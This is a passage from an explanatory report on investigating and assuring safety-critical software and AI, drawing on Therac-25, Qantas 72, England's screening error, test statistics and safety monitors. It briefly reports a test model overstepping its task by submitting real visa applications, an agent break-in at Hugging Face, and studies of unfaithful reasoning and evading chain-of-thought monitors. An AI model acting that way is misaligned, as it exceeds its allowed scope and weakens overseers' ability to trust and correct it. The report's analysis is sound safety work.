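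The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused the additional deaths. The Intercept article acknowledges this, naming the other changes and saying it is almost impossible to establish the role of AI in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. It claims only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to those who promised it would, but the same gaps in the data would also hide a real improvement. A stronger study would need a record of whether staff used Maven for each strike, and a comparison with strikes made under the same rules without it. Iraq and Syria cannot provide that comparison because Maven was introduced there in the same month.

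Better evidence exists on how well the software recognises objects. Manson's book, as Bot Mutiny reports, puts the first models' accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures justify caution, but they do not measure how often a strike hits the wrong people, because staff may discard a false detection, or act on a correct one and still kill civilians. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that the people inside were three farm workers going home, two of whom died. The military rejected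 the claim and never released the results of a second review.

The Intercept article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's technology was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians when wars happen, but gave no figures on civilian deaths.

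## Why do some failures remain unexplained?

Secrecy probably accounts for part of what outsiders do not know about the Minab strike. It was only one of several obstacles to explaining the failures of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. Investigators also lacked records, and the maker, unable to reproduce the fault, settled on a cause too early.

### Therac-25: an overdose that depended on typing speed

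Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses. The machine could treat with electrons or X-rays. X-rays required a beam current about 100 times stronger, and a turntable had to place a target and a filter between the beam and the patient. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the concentrated beam. An earlier model had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but the maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied largely on software in the Therac-25.

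Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. (Leveson, the software safety researcher, had appeared in the BBC programme.) The first overdose was in Marietta, Georgia. The hospital's physicist later estimated it at 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a normal single dose. The machine's printout feature was off, so there was no paper record of the treatment. When the physicist asked AECL whether the beam could have failed to spread out, its engineers said this was impossible.

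Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and the same thing happened four more times. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The company couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position. Its engineers simulated a failure of the switch, found some weaknesses and corrected them. AECL then told hospitals that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but admitted in its report to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause".

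The larger claim makes sense only if the switch caused practically all the danger. If it had caused 90 per cent of the risk, a perfect repair would still have left the other 10 per cent, making the machine only ten times safer.

The claim also hindered the next investigation. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. The staff suspected the slotted trays that held the shielding blocks but had already thrown the trays away. They also X-rayed the patient's heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL wrote that its machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded "cause unknown". Its physicist later explained that the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault after such an improvement in safety.

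In March 1986 a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, displayed "Malfunction 54" and badly burned a patient. AECL's engineers spent a day trying to reproduce the message, failed, and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later it burned another patient. Both men died of their overdoses. This time the operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked at the console until they could reproduce the message, which appeared only when they typed fast.

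The operator had entered "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it checked for changes only during the first part of that time. One routine read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. Another had already set the beam for X-rays and did not register the change. An engineer who typed the same data slowly would have seen no fault, and AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the data had to be entered quickly. As with the alarm failure in the 2003 blackout, the fault depended on the order in which two processes ran.

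The final overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different timing fault. A one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the program skipped its check of the turntable when the counter was zero. If the operator gave a command at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. AECL spent a week examining the hardware before finding the fault.

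Three of the six overdoses have an established software cause. Leveson and Turner concluded that there was no way to determine which errors caused the other three. The Hamilton accident resembles the second one at Yakima, but nobody can now test whether they had the same cause.

Secrecy made the accidents harder to explain. According to Hager, AECL's staff told him after the first Tyler accident that they knew of no other overdoses, although the company had investigated the Hamilton accident eight months earlier. The company treated its software design as proprietary. One person had written the program, and AECL employees questioned in a lawsuit could say nothing about that programmer's education or experience. At least three of the lawsuits ended in settlements. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, which left only partial information about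 how AECL developed and checked the software.

### Qantas Flight 72: a trigger that nobody found

An official investigation with good records can also leave a failure partly unexplained. On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight control computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 people seriously. The computers moved the aircraft's controls without a pilot's approval rather than giving advice, so the case is relevant to decision support only for what it shows about investigating software.

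The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) took more than three years to complete its investigation. Its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes two faults that had to coincide. Three units on the aircraft measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. One unit began sending brief false readings, or spikes. The flight control computers normally averaged the readings from the first two units, but if one of those differed markedly from the other readings, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead. This kept spikes out unless a second one arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, in which case the false reading could get through.

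Investigators could thus explain why the aircraft dived, but they could only partly explain the spikes. The unit's processor had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, so that an altitude, for example, might be sent as an angle, but they could not determine how this happened. They considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval radio station near the coast, and found each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, but there was too little evidence to tell.

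The fault was hard to explain partly because the unit worked normally after being switched off and on again. It was also extremely rare, with three known occurrences in over 128 million hours of operation. If every unit were equally prone to it, a laboratory running a thousand of them day and night would wait nearly five years, on average, to see it once. The ATSB thought that only a few units were susceptible, since two of the three occurrences involved the same unit.

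Airbus could protect the aircraft without knowing what triggered the spikes. It redesigned the way its computers handled the readings so that spikes of this kind could no longer pitch the aircraft down. The maker of the faulty unit could do little to prevent the spikes without knowing their mechanism, so it improved the unit's ability to detect them instead.

### Breast screening in England: the algorithm that worked as designed

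AECL blamed a switch, although the evidence pointed at best to several possible causes. British officials were just as quick to blame software in 2018. On 2 May the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that a "computer algorithm failure" dating back to 2009 had left an estimated 450,000 women without an invitation to their last breast screening (Parallel Parliament, 2018). Seven months later the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that the algorithm had worked as its designers intended.

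The dispute was about what "up to 70" means. The programme had always invited women by calendar year of birth. Under a new specification from November 2013, women should receive an invitation within 36 months of their previous screening "until they reach the age of 71". A woman born in November 1944 and screened in June 2012 would be due again in June 2015, when she would still be 70, so the specification entitled her to another screening. But the software treated her as 71 throughout 2015 and her routine screening as finished.

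A second algorithm made the failure harder to explain. It was used in AgeX, a research trial testing whether screening slightly younger and older women saved lives, to choose at random who would get the extra invitations. It too used year of birth, so it put some 70-year-olds into the group that received none. One screening unit had noticed this in March 2017 and asked the supplier, Hitachi, to use the full date of birth. Hitachi replied, correctly, that the algorithm was doing what the programme had set it up to do.

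Public Health England, which investigated, took the 2013 specification as the standard and concluded that the software did not meet it. The trial's researchers and the agency's own quality assurance lead told it otherwise, but it followed legal advice based on an incomplete account of the facts. The mistaken diagnosis also inflated the count. According to Public Health England's internal review, officials counted back to 2009 partly because the trial had started then and they suspected its code. They therefore judged invitations from as early as 2009 by a document written in 2013. The figure of 450,000 also included women who had died or moved away. Officials eventually offered about 122,000 women another screening.

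The review did find about 5,000 women who should have been invited to screening under any interpretation of the rules. These cases resulted from mistakes in using two awkward computer systems and from delayed screening rounds.

It is now clear how the computers behaved, but nobody has explained the sentence that started the trouble. The review found no complete records of why someone added it, and none of the three organisations responsible could establish how the document was approved. The review considered the sentence an error but left open whether it had changed government policy. If it had not, most of the women had not missed anything they were entitled to.

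### Blaming the operator, and behaviour that nobody wrote

More often the early blame falls on a person. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) attributes this partly to hindsight, which makes it easy to see what an operator did wrong and hard to see why it looked sensible at the time. Its example is the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway in May 2016 while Autopilot was on. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay engaged. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, agreed that both drivers had made errors. But it also found that the car's system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path and could not have done so, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention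 for long periods. Tesla's wording suggested a momentary lapse, and an investigation that accepted it would have missed a permanent limitation in every car with the same system.

Each of these cases had a rule, a circuit or a sentence that somebody could find, but a failure in a learned system may have none. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had been supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form, but found the real form on a State Department website when the copy failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic could establish what the model had done, but no programmer had written an instruction to try the live site, so there was no faulty line to correct. The reasons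 lay somewhere in the combination of the model's training and the situation. The model was carrying out a task rather than supporting a decision, but the same difficulty arises with learned systems that advise.

### What investigators would need on record

In 1990 Fox demanded that people be able to establish the reasons for an error, but proposed no mechanism for doing so. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Fox and Thomson (2003) suggested that medical systems might have "black box functions" like those in transport, which would keep two logs. One, the clinical audit trail, would hold the patient's data, the decisions taken and the orders issued. The other would record the program's internal operations and its exchanges with other systems, with the time of each. They offered this as an option for cases where the risk to patients justified the expense.

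The cases above suggest what such a recorder should hold.

| Record | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, in order and with times | At Tyler, the explanation depended on one operator's memory of her keystrokes |
| Output, including messages on screen | At Yakima in 1987, the operator thought a message might have vanished too quickly to read |
| What the user did next | At Yakima, nobody was sure whether the operator had reset the turntable by hand or from the console |
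| Software version and settings | The hospital in the penicillin example could not rerun rules it had replaced |
| Reasons for design decisions | Nobody can explain the sentence in the 2013 screening specification |

Reproducing a language model's answer requires the exact weights, any hidden instructions and documents supplied with the question, and the random choices made while generating the answer. Without these, the same question may produce a different answer, as the doctors in the bromide case had to accept. If a supplier runs the model on its own computers and later withdraws it, the hospital cannot repeat the event from its log alone.

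A recorder also captures only the data its designers chose to record. The one on the Qantas flight captured the spikes, which made the rest of the investigation possible, but it did not record what had gone wrong inside the processor.

### Recorders and investigators for AI in 2026

Many AI products keep logs, but AI has no equivalent of the flight recorder, with common contents and a duty to preserve them. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists record-keeping and incident reporting among the Act's requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These duties do not take effect until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety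 component. Engineers are still writing the standards that would specify what to log. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at an earlier stage.

Explaining a failure also requires someone independent to read the logs. Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, argues that those who govern AI safety should learn from air crash investigators. Bodies like the ATSB are independent of the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator. They investigate to prevent future accidents and leave blame to the courts. They can also compare cases. An investigator with access to all eleven Therac-25 machines would have had two overdoses to compare by the end of July 1985, whereas each hospital had only its own. Even in aviation, though, national agencies have left too many accident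 reports unpublished, as Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports.

AI has no such body. England does have an independent investigator for health care generally, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which discussed AI in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). For the most capable general-purpose models, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that outsiders investigate them. Its main example is a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.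 The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered.

The White House's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a process for this. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents, as Hoefer describes. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported at the end of November that companies still decided how, when and what to report. The public AI Incident Database (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*) now has at least 1,697 entries. It is useful for finding cases, but many entries rest on news stories, which seldom include the inputs or the software version.

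### Can the system explain itself?

Some developers hope that better explanation methods will make up for these problems, but "explanation" can mean either a description of how a system works in general or evidence of why it produced a particular output on a particular day. AECL could not explain the Therac-25 overdoses at Tyler even though it had the whole program, while Hager could show exactly what set them off without access to the code.

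General explanations can still prevent harm. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One method produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered the risk. Asthmatic patients did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, but a system that used this pattern to send them home could have killed them. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it had presumably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

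To explain a single output, an investigator can still change an input and run the system again, but changing inputs one at a time can mislead. Suppose an alarm sounds if a patient has either a fever or low blood pressure, and this patient has both. The alarm still sounds if the investigator removes either symptom alone, so neither appears to matter. A popular alternative, the Shapley value, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Here each symptom makes the whole difference when added first and none when added second, so each scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. This is a more sensible answer, but it only divides credit between the symptoms. An alarm that needed both symptoms would produce the same scores, so an investigator who saw only the scores could not tell which kind of alarm it was.

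Developers often use saliency maps to explain an image classifier's decisions. These maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly drove the decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods of making them by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. The maps should then have changed. With several methods they did, but a few methods kept producing much the same maps. A doctor looking at one of these unchanged maps would see a plausible outline of the object in the picture but learn nothing about the network.

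Language models can write out their reasoning, but this explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what produced the answer. Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a known influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant cues to multiple-choice questions, such as making "(A)" the right answer in every worked example. The cues cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

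Models trained to reason at length before answering did better, but still performed poorly. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models hints and checked whether they acknowledged the hints that changed their answers. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages may not apply to current models, but the same method would work on any successor.

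Tracing a model's internal computation can reveal that its explanation of an answer does not match how it produced that answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. Such tracing is much better evidence of how a model reached its answer than the model's own account, but it is slow, and the researchers got a satisfying result for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

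These tests may well make written reasoning look worse than it is. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, point out that a model can use a hint without writing anything down, but has to use the text as working memory when a problem is hard enough. The text must then contain much of the real computation. This is less helpful to an investigator when the model can do more without writing, and a recommendation about penicillin may be easy enough to need no written reasoning.

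## Can testing or design make a system safe enough to run unsupervised?

An explanation comes too late for the people a failure has already harmed. Anyone who wants to let a system act without approval needs evidence beforehand that it will rarely fail. The obvious way to get that evidence is to test the system many times and count the failures.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it has to act, and that these occasions, called demands, are independent of one another. The chance that it handles *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below some limit needs a long run of successes. The run must be so long that a system at the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of achieving it:

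(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, a tester needs about 30,000 demands without a failure for 95 per cent confidence, or about 46,000 for 99 per cent. For a system that runs continuously, the tester counts hours instead of demands.

The industrial standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a safety function may fail. The table shows how much failure-free testing it would take to demonstrate each level with 95 per cent confidence, as Ladkin and Littlewood calculated in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015).

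| Level | Failures per demand, below | Demands needed | Failures per hour, below | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Civil aircraft have a stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. The target is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that barely met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

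Testing is practical when the reliability target is lower. Engineers put the main shutdown software at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim, at 99 per cent confidence, of fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. That claim requires 4,603 demands without a failure. The target could be modest because the reactor also had a simple backup system that contained no software. Littlewood and Wright pointed out in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997) that even a perfect result leaves a 1 per cent doubt. The true failure rate could still be above one in 1,000, even disastrously so, and the test does not show how far above.

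### What one failure does to the claim

If the system fails once during the test, the tester has to allow for the chance of seeing either no failures or one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 4.74/*p*.

To claim that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, a tester now needs to run about 47,400 demands in total. A tester who stops at 30,000 can claim only that it fails less than once in about 6,300.

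In practice nobody would license a shutdown system with a known fault, so the developers would repair it and test it again. Littlewood and Wright showed that repeating the same test can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence that the software is poor. Under their rule, a system that failed on its first demand in a test like Sizewell's would need 6,634 further successes, while one that failed on the last demand would need 2,033. Developers who can repeat the same test without limit will eventually pass, even if they fix nothing. For example, a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1 per cent chance of passing each attempt and a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once in a hundred attempts. Even the stricter rule does not account for a repair that introduces a worse fault.

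### Two short cuts that fall short

Developers can try to save time by repairing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward, but the gains shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini applied this method to the test records of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up and get removed first. The remaining ones take longer and longer to find, and removing each makes less difference. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

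A second shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority result. Butler and Finelli calculated how reliable this would be in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991; fuller version 1993). If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours.

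The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. If they don't, the chance of failure in any given hour could be as high as about one in 100. Butler and Finelli mainly argued that no experiment can establish independence at these levels of reliability. The voting system fails whenever two versions fail together, so showing that this almost never happens takes as much testing as the whole system would have needed. Littlewood and Strigini cited experiments in which voting improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Versions can fail together because some inputs are hard for every team to handle. For example, if three teams had worked from a specification that omitted the moon, their programs would probably all have mistaken its echo for missiles.

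### Evidence from design, proof and use

Aircraft software has a good safety record although nobody has tested it for billions of hours. Engineers reply to the statisticians that they also examine how a program works. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) explains how to combine this evidence with test results. If assessors are 95 per cent confident that a program has no faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without failing, they can expect about 10*n* more failure-free hours. An airline might need confidence in only the first 100,000 hours, while few copies of the program are in service, and 10,000 hours of testing without a failure would provide it. Each year of safe operation would then support the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objected that this exposes the earliest users to more risk, though he accepted the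 method when the initial confidence is justified.

The prediction depends almost entirely on that initial confidence. For an observer who knows nothing about the program, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) that it will survive another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure. After 10,000 such hours, the chance of surviving 100,000 more is only 9 per cent. Before any testing, an observer who is 95 per cent sure that the program has no faults must be at least 95 per cent sure that it will survive 100,000 hours. In the worst case, 10,000 hours without failure raise this figure only to about 96 per cent.

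The original 95 per cent therefore needs a good justification, which the record of the development method could provide. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all *n* of its past uses, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will do so again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 90 per cent after eight successes. But few companies can show even eight successes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that there was still little hard evidence of how well the practices recommended in standards worked. IEC 61508 mostly prescribes methods of development. Ladkin and Littlewood found it odd that the standard sets a target for the safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share.

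Mathematical proof can give stronger grounds for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini worried in 1993 that proofs may contain mistakes, but they expected better tools to greatly reduce these, and computer checking now does. They also worried that a proof covers only a description of the system and its surroundings, which is why one would not have helped at Thule.

Long use is the most direct evidence of safety, but it comes only after people have taken the risk, and even millions of hours without a failure support only a limited claim. General Electric's system had run for more than three million hours without the fault that silenced FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. By the formula above, this supports a claim of less than one such failure per million hours. At close to that rate, a hundred control rooms running day and night could still have nearly one failure a year between them.

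Littlewood and Strigini, like Parnas, doubted that anyone could recognise a very reliable system in advance, but unlike Thompson, they did not call such systems impossible. In 2011 they objected to readers who attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

### When the conditions or the software change

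The arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A failure rate is an average over the inputs the system receives. Suppose the penicillin system fails for every allergic patient and no one else, and its developers screen out people with allergies before testing it on 30,000 volunteers. It makes no mistakes, so they claim an error rate below one in 10,000. In a hospital where 10% of patients are allergic, its error rate would be 10%.

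Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that the mix of inputs in the new use must be identical to the mix in the old one, not just similar. Some programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches them into maintenance mode. The operating records would probably not include that combination. If it occurs now and then in a new installation, the program will fail there despite a perfect history. In another of their examples, a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Sheffield's screening program had a similar weakness, because its ten good years included no dates after 1999.

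An update raises the same problem, because the existing record belongs to the old version. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes show that a change to one module cannot affect another, and so keep part of their evidence. They cannot do this when they retrain a learned system. According to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, correcting one error affects the system's behaviour on every input. Nobody can predict these effects for any but the simplest models.

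If a supplier retrains a medical model every three months, the 30,000-demand test has to be repeated each time. A computer might run it in hours, but somebody has to decide whether each answer is right. At five minutes a case, this would take a specialist 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. Littlewood and Strigini observed that as fast computers made long simulated tests feasible, more of the remaining doubt was about the test equipment and the judgement of what counts as a failure. If the people marking the answers share a mistaken belief with the developers, extra tests will not expose it.

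### Checking rules for contradictions and gaps

Engineers can examine an expert system's rules as well as its outputs. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) surveys methods for verification, which checks whether the system is consistent and meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it makes good decisions.

Programs can do much of the verification by searching the rule base for suspicious patterns. In the penicillin system, they might find:

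- conflicting rules, if one rule recommends penicillin for a streptococcal infection and another excludes it under the same conditions;
- a subsumed rule, if one rule proposes penicillin for any streptococcal infection and a second proposes it for a streptococcal infection with fever, which the first already covers;
- circular rules, if a drug counts as suitable because the system recommends it, and the system recommends it because it is suitable;
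- a dead end, if a rule concludes that the patient has weak kidneys and no other rule uses that conclusion.

These patterns may not be errors. A developer may have written two conflicting rules on purpose, so that the doctor sees both options. Missing rules are harder to find. Tables like those for ONCOCIN soon become unmanageable, since twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations. The tables also leave out any condition that nobody thought of.

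Knowledge about the subject can sometimes reveal gaps in a system's rules. O'Keefe and O'Leary compare this to checking a description of a living room. Someone who knows what living rooms contain will notice if the couch is missing or a bathtub is included. A program called TEIRESIAS applied this idea to new rules for MYCIN. A checker that knew every set of prescribing rules should mention allergies would catch the fault in the penicillin system. But someone has to supply that knowledge, keep it up to date and check it for gaps too.

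A rule base can also pass every check and still be medically wrong. If all its rules give children the adult dose, they don't contradict one another. A treatment that was standard when the specialist wrote the rules may later turn out to be harmful. Fox and Thomson accepted that nobody can prove a medical knowledge base clinically complete or objectively correct, since it can only record current professional and scientific opinion. They recommended that clinicians review the rules, try them on standard cases and have an easy way to report problems.

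### Fox's engineering programme

Fox spent the decade after the 1990 editorial trying to turn its requirements into engineering practice. In the early 1990s, the RED project ("Rigorously Engineered Decisions") set out to design systems that people could trust to make decisions and carry out plans. Fox and Subrata Das followed it with the book *Safe and Sound* in 2000. Fox's summary, *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001), presents PROforma as the central part of this work. PROforma is a language based on formal logic in which developers specify medical decisions and care plans. It gave developers a firmer basis for checking a design, and the book treated managing hazards as a separate task.

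Fox and Thomson proposed matching the effort to the danger. Developers would start with a short hazard analysis and put the system at one of four levels:

- Level 1: its advice could itself cause significant harm, for example by recommending a drug that the patient must not have.
- Level 2: its advice should be harmless, but it may overlook a condition that needs treatment.
- Level 3: it may fail to anticipate a later problem, for example by not telling other staff what it has done.
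- Level 4: neither use nor misuse has any identifiable effect on patients' health.

Systems at the first three levels would need a fuller analysis. In HAZOP, one common method, analysts take each piece of information in turn and consider what would happen if it were wrong, late or absent. For the penicillin system, asking what would happen if allergy information were absent quickly leads them to the fatal recommendation. The developers must then ensure that the system never recommends a drug to a patient who is allergic to it. They add a rule and a compulsory question about allergies, and test both. They record the hazard, the change and their reasons in a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

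Fox and Thomson also suggested "guardian" functions that run while the system is in use. A guardian would flag unusual or possibly harmful events, and could intervene if a decision looked inappropriate or if nobody had acted on a hazard. It might therefore catch a mistake missed during design.

In a 2014 interview for Muehlhauser's *John Fox on AI safety*, Fox said that suppliers had concentrated on winning and keeping customers and that "safety always takes a back seat". He had expected AI developers to accept the kind of duty that drug companies have, but called this expectation naïve in retrospect and concluded that the industry would probably need regulation.

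### The safety monitor in Elektra

Railway engineers had already built something like a guardian. An interlocking is the equipment that stops a signaller from setting points and signals in a combination that could make trains collide. Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic one, Elektra, in 1985. As Kantz and Koza explain in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (1995), it has two channels of different design. The first does the work of the interlocking. The second is a safety monitor, and it is itself a rule-based expert system, with between 100 and 200 safety rules planned for the prototype. In simplified form, it works like this:

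1. A signaller requests a route for a train.
2. The main channel works out which points to move and which signals to clear.
3. Before a command reaches the track, the monitor compares it with the state of the track and with its own rules. One rule might forbid moving points while a train is on them.
4. If the command breaks no rule, the equipment carries it out. If it breaks one, the monitor blocks it and the signal stays red.

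Elektra also runs its computers in groups of three, so that two can outvote one that breaks down. This protects against broken hardware but not against a design mistake, which all three would share, so the second channel has a different design. In January 2002 Alcatel delivered an Elektra system controlling 188 sets of points in the freight yard at Wels, according to Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002).

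A monitor's task is easier than that of the system it checks. Elektra's monitor only has to recognise dangerous commands, not find good routes, so engineers can keep it small and examine it thoroughly. If it works and has correct information, it will block any command that breaks its rules before the command reaches the track, whatever is wrong with the main channel. This would be true even if the main channel were a neural network that nobody understood.

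A safety monitor doesn't cover a danger that nobody wrote a rule for. If it can only block outputs, it also can't supply missing ones, such as the sepsis alerts that Epic's model failed to give. This kind of monitor is suitable only where blocking is safe, since a red signal merely delays a train but withholding a drug may kill the patient.

A monitor is also less effective if it relies on the same information as the main system. Suppose the main system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 demands and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in a million demands. But if a tenth of the main system's errors come from a faulty record that also misleads the monitor, the rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Independence is hard to prove, but engineers can partly avoid having to prove it by making the monitor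 very simple. They may then be able to justify high confidence that the monitor has no faults that could coincide with the main system's, though a faulty record could still mislead it.

The same reasoning led to a limit that Littlewood and Strigini reported from the British nuclear industry. Its guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety equipment.

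### Monitors and safety cases for learned systems

Testing supports weaker claims about a learned system because assessors lack initial confidence that it is free of faults. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody understands the inner workings of these systems well enough to justify that confidence. Adelard adds that learned systems usually have no complete specification. If developers could state the right output for every input, they could probably write an ordinary program instead. In practice the training data serves as the specification, and it may not match what the designers meant.

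British nuclear regulators expect evidence that safety software was developed to a high standard throughout, and that independent assessors have tested and analysed the result. Adelard found that learned systems weaken both kinds of evidence. Good practice in AI development is still changing, and following it does not remove faults as reliably as it does in conventional software. Independent assessors can often examine little besides the system's outputs, and they cannot test every possible input. Adelard judged it very unlikely that testing alone could provide the necessary confidence.

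Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with monitors, which they call guards. Their clearest example is an AI-flown drone that is safe as long as it stays within a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can track its position, and a conventional control system can take over if it leaves that airspace. Neither uses machine learning, so engineers can assess both by traditional methods.

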